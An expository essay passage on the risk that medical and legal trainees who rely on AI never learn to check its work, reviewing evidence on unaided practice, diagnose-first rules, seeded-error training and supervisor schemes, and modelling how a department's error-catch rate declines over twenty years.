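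Monnerat points out in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that there is still no direct causal evidence from clinical trainees for the risk these proposals address. Studies from other fields give some idea of how the main remedies might work.

Practising on cases without AI has the most support. In the Turkish school and in the Trio experiment, people who practised without AI did better afterwards than those who used an ordinary chatbot. But other students learned more with AI, and no experiment has followed trainee doctors for long enough to show how many unaided cases they need. Trainees also have to actually avoid AI during this practice. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem, so the researchers had to switch to another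 recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

Requiring trainees to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is meant to make them attempt the case themselves, but the evidence so far is disappointing. Walker and colleagues describe two American studies of when students get AI help, including only after an attempt, and neither found a significant benefit for learning. In a third study, of 42 undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting the AI rated it as less credible than did those who could use it freely. That could protect them from bad advice, but it might also make them reject good advice. Trainees can also satisfy the rule by typing a guess. Having a supervisor discuss the guess with them would probably help more, but these studies didn't test that.

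Practice on flawed AI output comes closest to teaching the skill a checker needs, but it has the weakest evidence. The closest study is of the introductory programming course in which software inserted errors into the AI's programs, but a failed test had already exposed those errors. A medical school could run a better study by giving half its trainees AI-written diagnoses, some correct and some with seeded errors, and feedback after each decision. Without the correct diagnoses, the exercise might only teach trainees to reject everything. Several months later, the school could measure every trainee's catch rate and false-alarm rate on new cases.

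A supervisor can also teach checking during ordinary work. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI, a scheme from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for structuring a supervisor's conversation with a trainee who has used AI. The conversation covers the diagnosis, the evidence for it, feedback, teaching, and a recommendation about how to use AI. This could restore the correction step even when the trainee consulted the AI first, but only if the supervisor has time for the conversation.

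### Who will check in ten years

Employers can now give AI much of the routine work and have experienced staff review it. That may be efficient in the short term, but juniors used to gain their experience by doing that work. Suppose a hospital department has 30 specialists, who catch 44% of an AI's errors. One retires each year, and her replacement is a newly qualified doctor who never learns to check the AI's work and catches only 15%.

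After ten years, ten of the 30 are new doctors, and the department's average catch rate is about 34%. After twenty years it is about 25%. The average falls by about one percentage point a year, which nobody would notice in a yearly audit of reasonable size. Testing the new doctors separately would reveal the problem much sooner. If each group, new doctors and older specialists, checked 50 seeded errors, the expected gap of 29 points would be more than three times its standard error.

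If the department waits, the decline may be hard to reverse, because the specialists who could teach the new doctors are retiring. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that reliance on AI could reduce hospitals' capacity to train people, and notes that teachers may already have to supervise trainees' use of tools that the trainees understand better.

Individual employers also have a weak incentive to act. A law firm that has its juniors work some cases without AI pays for the extra hours now, and another firm may hire those juniors once they are good. Schwarcz, admitting he was being a little cynical, said many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. Licensing bodies are better placed to act because they can require everyone to pass an exam without AI before qualifying, whichever employer trained them.

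The profession may need fewer checkers if AI keeps improving, but someone still has to establish that it is good enough. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, needed a panel of five experienced chest radiologists to judge their AI. A profession that trained only a few such people would have to deliberately give them the thousands of unaided cases that earlier generations got from ordinary work.
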